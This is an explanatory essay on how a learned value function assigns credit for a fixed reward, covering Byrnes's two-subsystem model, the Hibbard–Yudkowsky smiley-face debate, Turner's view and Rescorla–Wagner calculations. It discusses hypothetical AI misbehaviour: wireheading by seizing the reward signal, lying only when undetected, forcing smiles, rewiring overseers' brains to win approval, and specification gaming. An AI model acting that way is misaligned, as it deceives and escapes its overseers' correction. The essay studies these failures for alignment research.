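# Which concept a learned value function comes to value when a hand-coded reward fires

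## How a fixed reward signal and a learned value function work together

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software, and also a theory of how animals learn. The learner tries things, and a numerical signal called the reward marks how well each attempt went. The reward for each situation is determined by a rule called the *reward function*, which is set in advance and doesn't change as the learner learns. For a chess program, a programmer writes the rule, which gives plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. In an animal, the genome supplies it, so that pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good.

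Reward often comes late, so a learner that has to act now needs an estimate of how things will turn out. Many systems train a second component, the *learned value function* (also called the critic), to predict reward. It changes with experience and guides choices from moment to moment. A designer who writes code that rewards an AI for human smiles fixes the reward function but controls the value function only indirectly. When the reward fires, a dozen concepts may be active in the learner, and any of them could gain value.

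### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives a detailed account of how the two components fit together. He is concerned about a future artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly software that can do whatever human minds can do) that learns the way brains learn, so he starts with the brain. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised January 2026) divides the brain into two parts.

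The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes holds that it "learns from scratch", meaning that its adjustable connections start out random and its early output is useless to the animal. It builds a *world model* from experience, a web of concepts with which the animal represents and predicts its surroundings and itself. It learns this model mostly by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors, which requires no reward. A *concept* here is any learned variable in the web that can be active or inactive in a given thought, such as grass, debt, or "myself getting lunch".

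The Steering Subsystem is the remaining tenth or less of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits, which Byrnes compares to the if-then rules in corporate tax software. For example, cold produces goosebumps, and a mouse runs when it sees an expanding dark blob in its upper field of view, which often means a bird. Some of these rules generate reward, and together they make up the brain's reward function. Byrnes uses them to explain why squirrels and people pursue such different things even though their cortices run vaguely similar learning algorithms. In his deliberately simplified version, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the human's brainstem rewards high social status.

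Both subsystems receive sensory input, through separate machinery. Visual input, for example, goes to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks this duplication was unavoidable, though the neuroscientist David Linden has cited it as a case of clumsy evolutionary design. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn a pattern for expanding dark blobs, but which neurons store the pattern depends on that mouse's experience, so the genome cannot specify a connection from them to the running-away circuit. It has to specify a separate, crude detector instead. For the same reason, an innate reward rule can respond to sweetness on the tongue but not directly to soy sauce, popularity or debt, which the brain represents only as patterns the cortex has learned. A programmer who writes a reward function for an AI that builds its own world model faces much the same constraint.

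The division is Byrnes's own synthesis, and people dispute parts of it. It resembles the "triune brain" that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized, which has a reptilian brain at the bottom, a newer limbic system around it and a still newer neocortex on top. Byrnes admits the resemblance but calls the older theory rubbish, since the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers. The more serious disagreement is over learning from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind comes with innate specialized modules, and from Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model cognition with probabilistic programs. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and, probably, Jeff Hawkins on his own side.

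An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* gives a sympathetic outside view of Byrnes's theory. Its writer proposed in 2016 that evolution equips the brain with many specific training signals, but still describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". The essay's supporting evidence is indirect. For example, Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A large stock of innate rules would have to be in those regions, but other theories could presumably explain the finding too.

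This dispute matters more for brains than for machines. If the cortex came with some concepts already in known places, innate rules could refer to those concepts directly, and there would be less to explain. An artificial learner that starts from random weights has no such concepts, and the split between a hand-written reward function and a learned predictor is ordinary engineering, found in all actor-critic methods. Byrnes regards today's chatbots as a profoundly different class of algorithm because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation.

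### What passes between the subsystems

In Byrnes's account, the Learning Subsystem contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors called Thought Assessors. Each takes the concepts active in the current thought as input and predicts one signal of the Steering Subsystem, such as salivation, goosebumps or cortisol release. The value function is the one that predicts *valence*, which is how good or bad the thought is, all things considered. Together, the predictions turn a thought that innate circuits could not otherwise process into a list of quantities that those circuits can use.

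The Steering Subsystem returns two kinds of signal. The first is a thought's actual valence. A thought with high valence persists and can start to drive action, while a thought with negative valence is replaced by another. The second is a correction, which gives the value that each guess should have had.

Much of the time, the innate circuits have no information of their own, and the predictor's guess serves as the actual valence. For example, someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater climbs for thirty seconds without feeling any warmer, and the guess sets the valence throughout. When the sweater goes on, the sensation of warmth reaches the brainstem, and the innate circuits override the guess with a value of their own, which brings in new evidence from the reward function.

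Textbooks define value a little differently, as the expected sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Byrnes's predictor predicts only the next override. As evidence, he says that forty seconds of pain from a stubbed toe does not seem to him afterwards twice as bad as twenty. He doubts that the choice matters much to the larger picture.

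### One bite of cake

Byrnes traces his wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, from start to finish. As he lifts his first ever bite to his mouth, the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" is active in his world model, and the predictors output a guess of mild pleasure. If asked, he would sincerely say that the cake will be delicious. But that belief is in the world model, and the predictors learn only from the brainstem's corrections.

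When he tastes the cake, the taste signal splits. One branch goes to the gustatory cortex and feeds the world model. The other goes to the medulla, in the brainstem, where innate circuits combine it with his current bodily state and trigger a strong reaction of saliva, hormones, a changed heart rate and high valence. The predictors had output only a low value. The difference, reward received minus reward predicted, is the *prediction error*. It changes the predictors' connections so that they output a higher value the next time "myself eating prinsesstårta" is active.

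This last step is *credit assignment*, the process that changes the value of some concepts and not others after a reward. Through it, an innate rule about certain tastes has led the value function to respond to a particular cake, which no genome could have specified.

Planning needs no further reward. An idle thought of the cake now has slightly positive valence, a workable plan to get one has more, and a decision to call the bakery has still more. Since thoughts with higher valence displace the others, thinking tends to move from musing about cake towards ordering one. Byrnes concedes that he has no rigorous model of this part. He used to explain it by how strongly the concept was active, but a vivid daydream of eating the cake probably activates the concept far more than a trip to the cash machine for money to buy eggs and milk, even though the trip is likelier to end in cake. He now supposes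 that other signals in the cortex, which he does not identify, distinguish viable plans from fantasies, and that the predictors come to use those signals very early in life.

### What a learner can want

The value function can assign value only to something already in the world model. A person might enjoy a nameless pattern of sound on first hearing it, but before then they cannot like it or plan to bring it about. Byrnes predicts that if you asked people whether they already liked their boyfriend a year before they knew he existed, they would say no.

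Reward may arrive when the learner has no concept that matches what the reward function responds to, let alone what the designer intended. Early in training, the learner has no concepts at all. Credit for the reward can go only to concepts the learner already has.

The current value function scores plans, and its scores can differ a good deal from the reward those plans would bring. Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly neutral. His world model predicts the reward fairly well, but his value function has never been corrected by the experience. This is why people become addicted to cocaine by using it and not by reading about it. An AI of the same design could likewise predict that some action would yield enormous reward and have no inclination to take it. This is a reason to doubt the common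 claim that such a system would try to maximize its future reward, at least for rewards it has never sampled. When the system first experiences such a reward, its value function starts to adjust.

### Hard work or lucky underwear

The concept that deserved the credit was obvious in the cake example, but it is less obvious in another example from Byrnes. Someone wins a prize and is pleasantly surprised. Their brain can credit hard work and skill, or the lucky underwear they happen to be wearing. The surge of pleasure is equally large in both cases, and the innate rules that produced it don't refer to work or underwear. The winner may act quite differently before the next contest depending on which concept got the credit.

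Byrnes describes credit assignment as a "dumb algorithm" outside direct voluntary control. To a first approximation, he says, it credits whatever thought is active when the reward fires. But a thought has many parts, and the reward function does not determine how much credit each one gets.

An error in the world model can also assign credit to the wrong concept. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), Byrnes imagines that a woman named Tessa punches him in the stomach and that he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. From then on he is skittish around Jessa. The punch and the pain were real, and the update worked as usual, but it relied on a mistaken belief about who threw the punch.

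### Outer and inner alignment

Byrnes defines alignment as an AGI having the motivations its designers intended, whatever those were. He divides it into outer and inner alignment, both of which have to hold. *Outer alignment* means that the reward function agrees with the designers' intentions, so the system gets more reward when it does what they intended and less when it does not. *Inner alignment* means that the learned value function agrees with the reward function, so the value of a plan reflects the reward to expect from carrying it out. Researchers also call failures of outer alignment *specification gaming* and failures of inner alignment *goal misgeneralization*, and Byrnes treats the terms in each pair as near-synonyms.

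An AI agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners scored points by spinning in circles while on fire, although its programmers wanted it to follow the course. The points were the reward and the agent collected plenty of them, so the fault lay in the reward function. By contrast, suppose that trainers catch and penalize every lie an AI tells during training. The rewards are then correct, but they fit a value function that assigns low value to getting caught as well as they fit one that assigns low value to lying. The two functions differ when a lie would go unnoticed. Getting caught is here a *proxy*, a different concept that accompanies the intended one during training, and the unnoticed lie is a *separating case*, a situation in which one occurs without the other.

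*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, introduced both terms to describe a somewhat different setup. In that paper, an outer search comparable to evolution produces an entire learning system with its own goals. In Byrnes's version, a programmer writes the reward function by hand, much as the genome specifies a brain's reward function, and the system learns its value function during its lifetime.

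Which concept a learned value function comes to value is mainly a matter of inner alignment, since the question arises once the reward function is already in place. However, the term doesn't fit perfectly. Byrnes defines a value function as inner-aligned when it predicts reward accurately, but a perfectly accurate one would give a very high score to a plan to seize control of the reward signal, which is known as wireheading. A coarse reward function raises a milder form of the same problem. Its designer wants the value function to value something that the reward signal only roughly tracks, so strictly speaking, she wants some degree of inner misalignment. Byrnes avoids this problem by judging each credit-assignment update on whether it brings the value function closer to the designer's intention, even if it makes the function's predictions of reward worse.

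## The dispute over rewarding an AI for human smiles

Bill Hibbard made an early proposal to base an AI's reward function on human happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he suggested giving machines an innate emotion, unconditional love for all humans, as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes in them.

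In his recipe, relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the trained recognizer into a more powerful machine, so that happy people produced positive reward and unhappy people negative reward. The powerful machine would also learn to predict future human happiness and treat its predictions as values. In Byrnes's terms, the hard-wired recognizer is the reward function, and the predictor roughly corresponds to the learned value function.

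Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing the machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He thought a better model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006. He imagined a superintelligence that gets its values from a neural network trained to recognize smiling faces. If the network also counts a tiny smiley face as a smile, the machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. The machine would seem to work well during development and cause disaster only after it had become smarter than its programmers.

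Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not enough to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face.

### Three separate questions

The two men were arguing about three questions at once:

- Can the system tell a smile from a picture of a smile? That depends on its world model.
- What does the reward function fire on? In Hibbard's design, that depends on the recognizer the engineers installed.
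- Which concept does the learned value function attach to? That depends on credit assignment.

What an AI knows, what its smile recognizer fires on, and what it values can all differ. The AI might know that a molecule-sized face isn't a person, while its recognizer, trained years earlier and then frozen, still fires on one. Even if the recognizer is flawless, the AI might have come to value something that usually accompanied smiles in training, such as praise. Or the recognizer might fire on molecular faces, but the AI could have no interest in making any because it has never experienced the reward, just as Byrnes has no interest in cocaine because he has never tried it.

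Hibbard's charge of contradiction concerns whether a system can tell the two kinds of face apart. It would refute Yudkowsky only if any system that can do this must also be rewarded for the right kind and value that kind.

### Telling apart and classifying

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this in June 2006 on public mailing lists, under the subject line *Two draft papers*. In his opening post, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build recognizers that outperform people and aren't fooled by tiny pictures of smiley faces. In his second post, he pressed Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning fails to produce intelligence, or produces intelligence but fails to make it friendly. He thought the smiley-face story reached the second conclusion only by giving a brilliant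 machine one absurdly stupid part.

In his reply of 12 June, Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could tell the faces apart. Any program can do that by checking whether two images have the same pixels. But to classify an image as a smile, the machine has to draw a boundary around a set of examples, and nothing in the pixels marks where that boundary goes.

Yudkowsky (2008) expanded the point in a later essay, *Magical Categories*, by retelling a story about the US Army. He had never found an original source for it, and it may not be true. In the story, researchers took 100 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned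 to detect clouds. Testing it on the held-back photos couldn't expose the error, because they had the same difference in weather.

The examples leave an enormous number of concepts possible. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts every image into "smile" or "not a smile", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labeled image rules out only half of the concepts that remain.

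The same thing happens with images of three pixels. There are 8 possible images and 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. After someone labels five of the images, 8 concepts still fit all the labels. Each of the three unlabeled images is a smile under four of those concepts and not under the other four. The learner therefore can't use the labels alone to classify an image it hasn't seen. It also relies on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some concepts over others that fit the data equally well.

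Extra intelligence doesn't obviously supply the bias a designer wants. Yudkowsky thought that even a neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake of detecting clouds instead of tanks. He added that if the researchers had wanted a cloud detector and got a tank detector, they would have found the network just as stupid.

The trainers also couldn't easily add the missing example. Yudkowsky pointed out in his 6 June post that a weak AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody ever frowns at it for making them. Once it can make them, the vast number of tiny faces far outweighs human frowns, so correction no longer works.

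### Hibbard's best answer

Hibbard's post of 15 June makes a much better argument than the charge of contradiction. He observed that people classify most things alike and depend on this to know what others mean. He therefore proposed rewarding the machine for agreeing with people about classifications. It would then learn the human consensus, and people clearly agree that a tiny molecular smiley face isn't a human. This would give the learner continuing correction instead of a fixed set of photos.

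By then Hibbard had abandoned the frozen recognizer. His 2004 design had two interacting processes. One learned to recognize humans and their happiness, and was rewarded by agreement from the humans it currently recognized. The other learned how to behave, and was rewarded by the happiness that the first process recognized. He still thought the 2001 idea might work, but he said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from it.

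A machine that gets reward for matching human labels may well learn to match them. But detecting the agreement requires another reward function, which has its own borderline cases. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a machine that makes tiny molecular speakers that play "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could reply that people don't count such speakers as human either. But the machine's idea of who is human comes from the same process that agreement is supposed to correct.

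People who agree about labels can also want very different things. A nurse and a torturer would agree about which prisoner is in pain. Hibbard reasoned that if reinforcement learning is enough for human intelligence, it is enough for a machine to classify things as humans do. Even if he is right, his conclusion is only about what the machine can recognize.

Yudkowsky also objected that even if the recognizer picked out exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles, a powerful machine could wire a human face into a permanent smile and manufacture copies. The reward function would then fire on smiles, as its designer specified, but he wanted happiness. Hibbard had asked for a fairer test, in which the machine models each person's long-term happiness, counts the dead as maximally unhappy and gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. These conditions all improve what the machine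 is rewarded for and would block some of the worst plans, but Yudkowsky thought they took the wrong approach altogether.

### From the recognizer to the machine's values

Yudkowsky often inferred what the machine wants directly from what its recognizer fires on. He wrote that the AI is the code, not something that receives the code and can hand it back if it is wrong. That inference is fair for a machine that directly searches for plans its recognizer will score highly, because nothing else determines what it wants. But Hibbard's machine was a reinforcement learner, whose values form through training.

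Hibbard, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, came close to the missing step when he described consciousness as a simulator for solving the temporal credit assignment problem, which is working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. A machine that solved this problem could know that telling a joke caused the smile and still come to value any of the joke, the smile, the laughter or the attention.

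The counting argument also applies to this step, because a record of past rewards fits many value functions, just as a set of labeled photos fits many concepts. Yudkowsky's 2015 version, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, is closer to this reading. In that version, the machine learns what is valuable from examples of happy, smiling people that its designers labeled as high-value events. He argued that raw cognitive power doesn't by itself prevent the bad outcome.

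This is the strongest form of Yudkowsky's case because it holds even if the machine has a perfectly accurate concept of a smile. It shows that the rewards don't determine which concept the learner comes to value, but not that the learner would value molecular smiley faces, since that depends on its biases and history. Yudkowsky expected the learner not to value the intended concept, partly because he thought no single deep abstraction fits the examples in the way people want.

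### Loosemore on incoherence

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College, took Hibbard's side. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he named the machine the Smiley Tiling Berserker and argued that it couldn't exist. He reasoned that any intelligent system knows its reasoning can fail, because its abstract concepts have unclear edges, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. When the programmers say that the smiley-face plan comes from a design error, the machine has strong evidence of a failure to which it knows it is prone, yet in the story it carries on regardless. In a later version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he added that such a machine would probably have ignored similar evidence throughout its development, and asked how it could have become superintelligent.

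Loosemore blamed the scenario on designs in which explicit goal statements control a logical reasoner. He preferred systems in which many weak constraints jointly determine both thoughts and motives, so that no single faulty definition can take over. He wrote that people are about seven billion working examples of this type, and that no human-level minds of the other type exist.

Loosemore also defended the idea of code that checks each plan with the programmers. Yudkowsky had worried that a machine might satisfy such a check by rewiring the programmers' brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why the machine wouldn't have to check the rewiring plan with them first. That is a good reply if the machine values their approval in the way they meant.

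A reader of the later essay raised the main difficulty. Suppose programmers try to define benevolence in code, call the result B001, and build a machine to maximize it. The machine may discover that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, but that gives it no reason to stop, because B001 is still what it maximizes. Loosemore answered that the reader was merely repeating the position his paper had refuted.

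The reader seems to be right. The machine is inconsistent only if it wants what its programmers intended or believes that its plan serves their intention. A machine that wants B001 can understand its programmers completely and have no false beliefs. Loosemore's argument therefore works for a machine that already values human intentions, but it leaves open how the machine would acquire that value. His many-constraints design offers some protection against a single bad definition, but it offers less if all the constraints came from the same training and that training never included the separating case.

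### Turner on many motives

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, posed a simpler version of the question in 2022. He imagined a large pretrained network that controls a body and acts in the world. You watch it through a webcam and press a button that delivers reward whenever its activities make you smile, so the setup doesn't rely on a smile recognizer that could be faulty. Turner asked what the agent would end up valuing.

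People commonly predict that an AI rewarded for human smiles would seize the reward button or paralyze a person's face into a smile. Turner thought both outcomes were possible but far from obvious. Predicting the paralyzed face requires claiming that a single concept gained control of the agent's decisions, and that it is the same concept people use to describe the setup. Reward strengthens the computations that led up to it, and those differ from one occasion to the next. An agent that earned reward by telling jokes to people nearby might acquire a tendency to tell jokes when someone is nearby. Other rewarded activities would leave other tendencies, each tied to the situations in which it had brought reward. Turner gave 80% credence to the claim that it is very hard to train an agent whose settled values contain only familiar quantities, such as the number of happy people. He expected the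 agent to value odd quantities as well, such as how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room.

The usual objection is that training favors compact solutions. A general planner with one simple goal might take up less of the network than a large collection of situational habits, and a more intelligent agent might merge its habits into broader goals. Turner replied that planning every action from scratch towards a fixed goal wastes computation. He added that people don't search in every situation for the best way to achieve one simple objective. Both sides argued from general features of learning, and neither had trained an agent of this kind.

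Turner's argument weakens confident predictions of smiley faces or frozen grins. It is little reason to expect the AI to be safe, and Turner expected that something would probably go wrong. Some people who use the smiley-face story say they never meant it as a forecast. They tell it because nobody knows how to rule out that outcome or something similarly bad. Turner's view is compatible with theirs.

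### What language models change

Current language models that accept images can easily tell a smiling person from a drawing of a smile and can explain why a galaxy of molecular smiley faces would make nobody happy. Hibbard was right on this point, and his prediction that machines could learn the human consensus has held up well for everyday cases.

Pretraining weakens part of Yudkowsky's argument. The AI he imagined had to learn the concept of a smile from labeled pictures alone, and he doubted that even a million of them would reliably rule out every molecular smiley face. A language model has already learned the ordinary concept from vast amounts of human writing and images before it receives any reward, so the reward only has to select among concepts it already has.

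New kinds of cases are harder to classify. Yudkowsky observed that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder, since nobody in ancient Greece faced that decision. Models have now been trained on many arguments about life support, but not on arguments about dilemmas that no one has faced yet.

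Language models can also help the reward function fire in the right cases. A smile may express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and a model that considers the context can tell which far better than a detector of upturned mouths. A designer could use such a model as the recognizer in Hibbard's scheme. But the model would still judge from the evidence it receives, and if it learned from human ratings, it may have learned what looks happy to a rater. An agent that searches hard for high scores could find situations where people look happy but aren't.

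Pretraining doesn't determine which concept the value function attaches to. It adds the intended concept, happiness, to the candidates, but it also adds others such as polite smiles, raters' approval, webcam images and reward buttons. Some of Turner's critics raised a related worry, that a pretrained model could press a reward button simply because its training text makes that the likely next action. Turner answered that knowledge about reward buttons belongs to the world model and isn't a motive. His answer holds only until the model first presses the button and is rewarded, because that reward can teach the value function to value pressing it.

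Hibbard's machine learns how to behave through reinforcement, which makes it closer to the systems that worry Byrnes than to a chatbot. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) wrote that he has no good plan for aligning such systems and doesn't think anyone else does either.

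## How one reward is divided among the concepts active at the time

Byrnes's first approximation is that the active thought gets the credit. This leaves open how much value each concept in the thought gains and what happens when the learner already expected the reward. He thinks the brain updates by gradient descent or something much like it. The simplest version of such an update is a rule psychologists have used for half a century to describe animal conditioning.

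### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, set out to explain how an animal comes to expect food or a shock after a signal such as a tone. Applied to concepts instead of tones, their rule is:

Δwᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Σw)

- wᵢ is the value of concept i, which psychologists call its associative strength, and Δwᵢ is the change in that value after one event.
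- Σw is the total value of all the concepts active at that moment, which is the learner's prediction.
- λ is the reward that arrives, or zero if none does. This makes λ − Σw the prediction error.
- αᵢ and β are learning rates between 0 and 1. αᵢ depends on how noticeable the concept is, and β on the kind of reward.

Concepts that aren't active at the time don't change.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule was new in comparing the reward with the summed value of all the active concepts. Earlier theories compared it with the value of each signal by itself, as Pearce and Bouton explain in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (2001). Two concepts that always occur together would then each climb to the full value of the reward, and the learner would keep predicting twice what it gets. The Rescorla–Wagner rule avoids this because all the active concepts share one error, so they stop changing once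 their total matches the reward.

Engineers already had the same rule. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published it in 1960 as a way to train simple artificial neurons, and *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020) calls the two rules "effectively identical". To see why, take a linear value function, V = Σwᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if concept i is active and 0 if it isn't. Measure its mistake by half the squared error, L = ½(λ − V)². Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers L, in proportion to the slope:

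−∂L/∂wᵢ = (λ − V)xᵢ

When a concept is active, xᵢ is 1, so its weight changes by the prediction error times a learning rate. If that rate is αᵢβ, this update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

Textbook gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight, but it gives more credit to concepts that are more strongly active. A concept's strength xᵢ multiplies both the size of the step its weight takes and that weight's effect on the prediction, so the concept's credit is proportional to xᵢ². A concept √3 (about 1.7) times as active as another therefore gets three times as much credit.

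### Smiles and happiness

Suppose a detector gives a reward of 1 for every smile (λ = 1, β = 1), and that during training people smile only when they are happy. The learner already has the concepts "smile" and "happiness", which are always active together. The learning rate is 0.3 for "smile", which is visible on the face, and 0.1 for "happiness", which the learner has to infer. Both values start at zero.

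The first smile produces an error of 1, so the weight for "smile" gains 0.3 and the weight for "happiness" gains 0.1. At the second smile the learner predicts 0.4, so the error is 0.6 and the gains are 0.18 and 0.06. At the third smile the error is 0.36. Each smile removes 40% of the remaining error, and "smile" always gets three quarters of the gain. After ten smiles the two weights add up to more than 0.99, and they settle at 0.75 for "smile" and 0.25 for "happiness".

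This learner now predicts its reward almost perfectly, but its value function gives 0.75 to a plan that would make someone smile without making them happy, and 1 to a plan that would do both. No event in training would have revealed this. If forcing a smile took much less effort than making the person happy, an agent that weighs value against effort might well prefer to force it.

Now suppose the learner has no concept of happiness at first, so "smile" is trained alone and its value reaches 1. When the learner later acquires the concept of happiness, that concept is active at every smile, but the learner already predicts the full reward. The prediction error is therefore zero, and "happiness" gains no value, however many happy people the learner sees. Psychologists call this blocking and have found it in many animals.

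A shorter head start has a smaller effect. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) derived the exact fraction by which p rounds of training on the first cue alone reduce what the second cue later gains. It is 1 − (1 − α)^p, where α is the first cue's learning rate. If five smiles are rewarded before "happiness" becomes active, the share going to "happiness" falls by 83%, from 0.25 to about 0.04. This percentage does not depend on how long the two cues are later trained together.

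### Forced smiles

Suppose some people now smile for a photographer without being happy. "Smile" is active and "happiness" isn't, so this case separates the two concepts. Its effect depends on whether the learner gets the reward.

"Smile" starts at 0.75 and "happiness" at 0.25. When the learner sees a smile without happiness, a detector that responds only to faces still gives the usual reward of 1. The learner predicted 0.75, so "smile" rises to 0.825, while "happiness" is inactive and does not change. At the next happy smile, the learner predicts 1.075 but receives 1. Because the error is negative, both concepts lose value until their total is back at 1, with "smile" at about 0.77 and "happiness" at about 0.23. "Happiness" has lost value although every happy smile received the full reward. Psychologists call this overexpectation, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)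 lists it among the model's correct predictions.

If the designer withholds the reward on forced smiles, "smile" falls from 0.75 to 0.525 instead. At the next happy smile, the learner predicts too little reward, and both concepts gain value until their total is 1 again. "Smile" ends at about 0.69 and the other concept at about 0.31.

Each forced smile moves 7.5% of one concept's remaining value to the other, as long as enough happy smiles occur between forced smiles for the total to recover. The table gives the weights after several forced smiles.

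| Forced smiles so far | Reward paid: "smile" / "happiness" | Reward withheld: "smile" / "happiness" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.77 / 0.23 | 0.69 / 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.89 / 0.11 | 0.34 / 0.66 |
| 30 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.07 / 0.93 |

Cases that separate smiling from happiness therefore help only when the reward is right on them. If a designer worried about the proxy adds more varied faces to the training but keeps the same detector, the problem gets worse, and "happiness" falls from a quarter of the value to almost none. Each happy person who doesn't smile also lowers the value of "happiness", because the smile detector gives no reward for them.

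A reward that is right most of the time gives most of the value to the intended concept. If forced smiles fool the detector one time in five, "smile" settles at around 0.2 and "happiness" at around 0.8. This assumes that the learner changes as readily after a missing reward as after one that arrives, which may not be true of animals. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that lets researchers set a separate β for each case, because some experimental results require it. If missing rewards count half as much, "smile" settles at around 0.33 with the same detector.

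Learning is also slow when cases that separate the two concepts are rare. It takes nine unrewarded forced smiles to halve the value of "smile", so if one smile in a thousand is forced, halving it takes about 9,000 smiles. *Keeping it simple* (2020) reports an argument by Widrow and Hoff that correlation between inputs harms their rule only when it exceeds 0.8. The correlation between smiles and happiness in this example is far above that. The weights would eventually reach the right values, but training might stop first.

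The rule also assumes that the value of "happiness" can't change while the concept is inactive, but human judgments about absent cues sometimes do change. Vogel, Glynn and Wagner (2015), in *Cue competition effects in human causal learning*, asked students to work out which foods gave a fictional patient an allergic reaction. Some students first saw that two foods together caused a reaction and then that one of them alone did not. They rated the other food about 26 points higher on a 100-point scale than a control food, although they hadn't seen it again. When the single food did cause a reaction, the rating of its partner didn't fall. A learner that remembers earlier pairings could perhaps move value to "happiness" as soon as it sees an unrewarded forced smile. But the students were judging causes, which is closer to what a world model does than to what a value function does.

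### Why the training history leaves the weights open

Go back to the training in which every smile is a happy one. On each occasion either both concepts are active or neither is. If neither is active, the prediction is zero whatever the weights. If both are, the prediction is the sum of the two weights, and the reward is 1. The whole history therefore imposes one condition:

w(smile) + w(happiness) = 1

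If "smile" and "happiness" always occur together and the reward is always 1, any two weights that sum to 1 predict the reward with zero error. The weights on "smile" and "happiness" could be 0.75 and 0.25, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. They could also be 3 and −2, which would make the learner dislike happiness. Another million happy smiles would not narrow the choice, because each would repeat the same equation. With ten concepts that always occur together, there is still one equation, so nine of the weights are free.

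The learner nevertheless ends up with one particular pair. Each update adds 0.3 times the error to "smile" and 0.1 times the error to "happiness", so one quantity never changes during this training:

w(smile)/0.3 − w(happiness)/0.1

If both weights start at zero, this quantity stays at zero, so "smile" always has three times the value of "happiness". Since the weights must add up to 1 after training, they end at 0.75 and 0.25. If "happiness" had started at 0.4, the same training would have ended at 0.45 for "smile" and 0.55 for "happiness". The data therefore determine only the sum of the weights, while the starting weights and learning rates determine how that sum is divided.

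The division also depends on the learning rule. Engineers often add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights to keep the weights from growing large. Among pairs of weights that add up to 1, that sum is smallest when both are 0.5, so the penalty would slowly pull the weights toward 0.5 each, even if "smile" had been fully trained first.

Yuille (2004), in *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*, proved that a generalized form of the rule can learn the true strengths of causes under two popular causal models. The proof requires the data to meet certain "genericity conditions", which must exclude causes that always occur together, because no method could separate their strengths.

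Qiao tested the effect of the rule in trained networks. Some language models use *linear attention*, which relates the words in a text to one another with less computation than standard attention. Its plain form adds up whatever occurs together, whether or not the outcome was expected. This is the most literal reading of Byrnes's first approximation. A variant called DeltaNet uses an update mathematically identical to the Rescorla–Wagner rule. After training on association tasks, models with this error-correcting update showed competition between cues, while those with the plain update did not. This is good evidence that the rule matters, but only for the short-term associations that a model forms while it reads. Qiao excludes the slow training of the network's own weights, which would produce a learned value function. Standard attention also has no exact equivalent among the conditioning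 models.

### Networks with more than one layer

Most artificial value functions are nonlinear networks with many layers, so no single weight is the value of happiness, but part of the argument still applies. When such a network predicts a reward perfectly, the error is zero, so the gradient of the squared error is also zero and the reward doesn't change the weights. A concept that arrives late therefore gets no credit from a reward the network already predicts.

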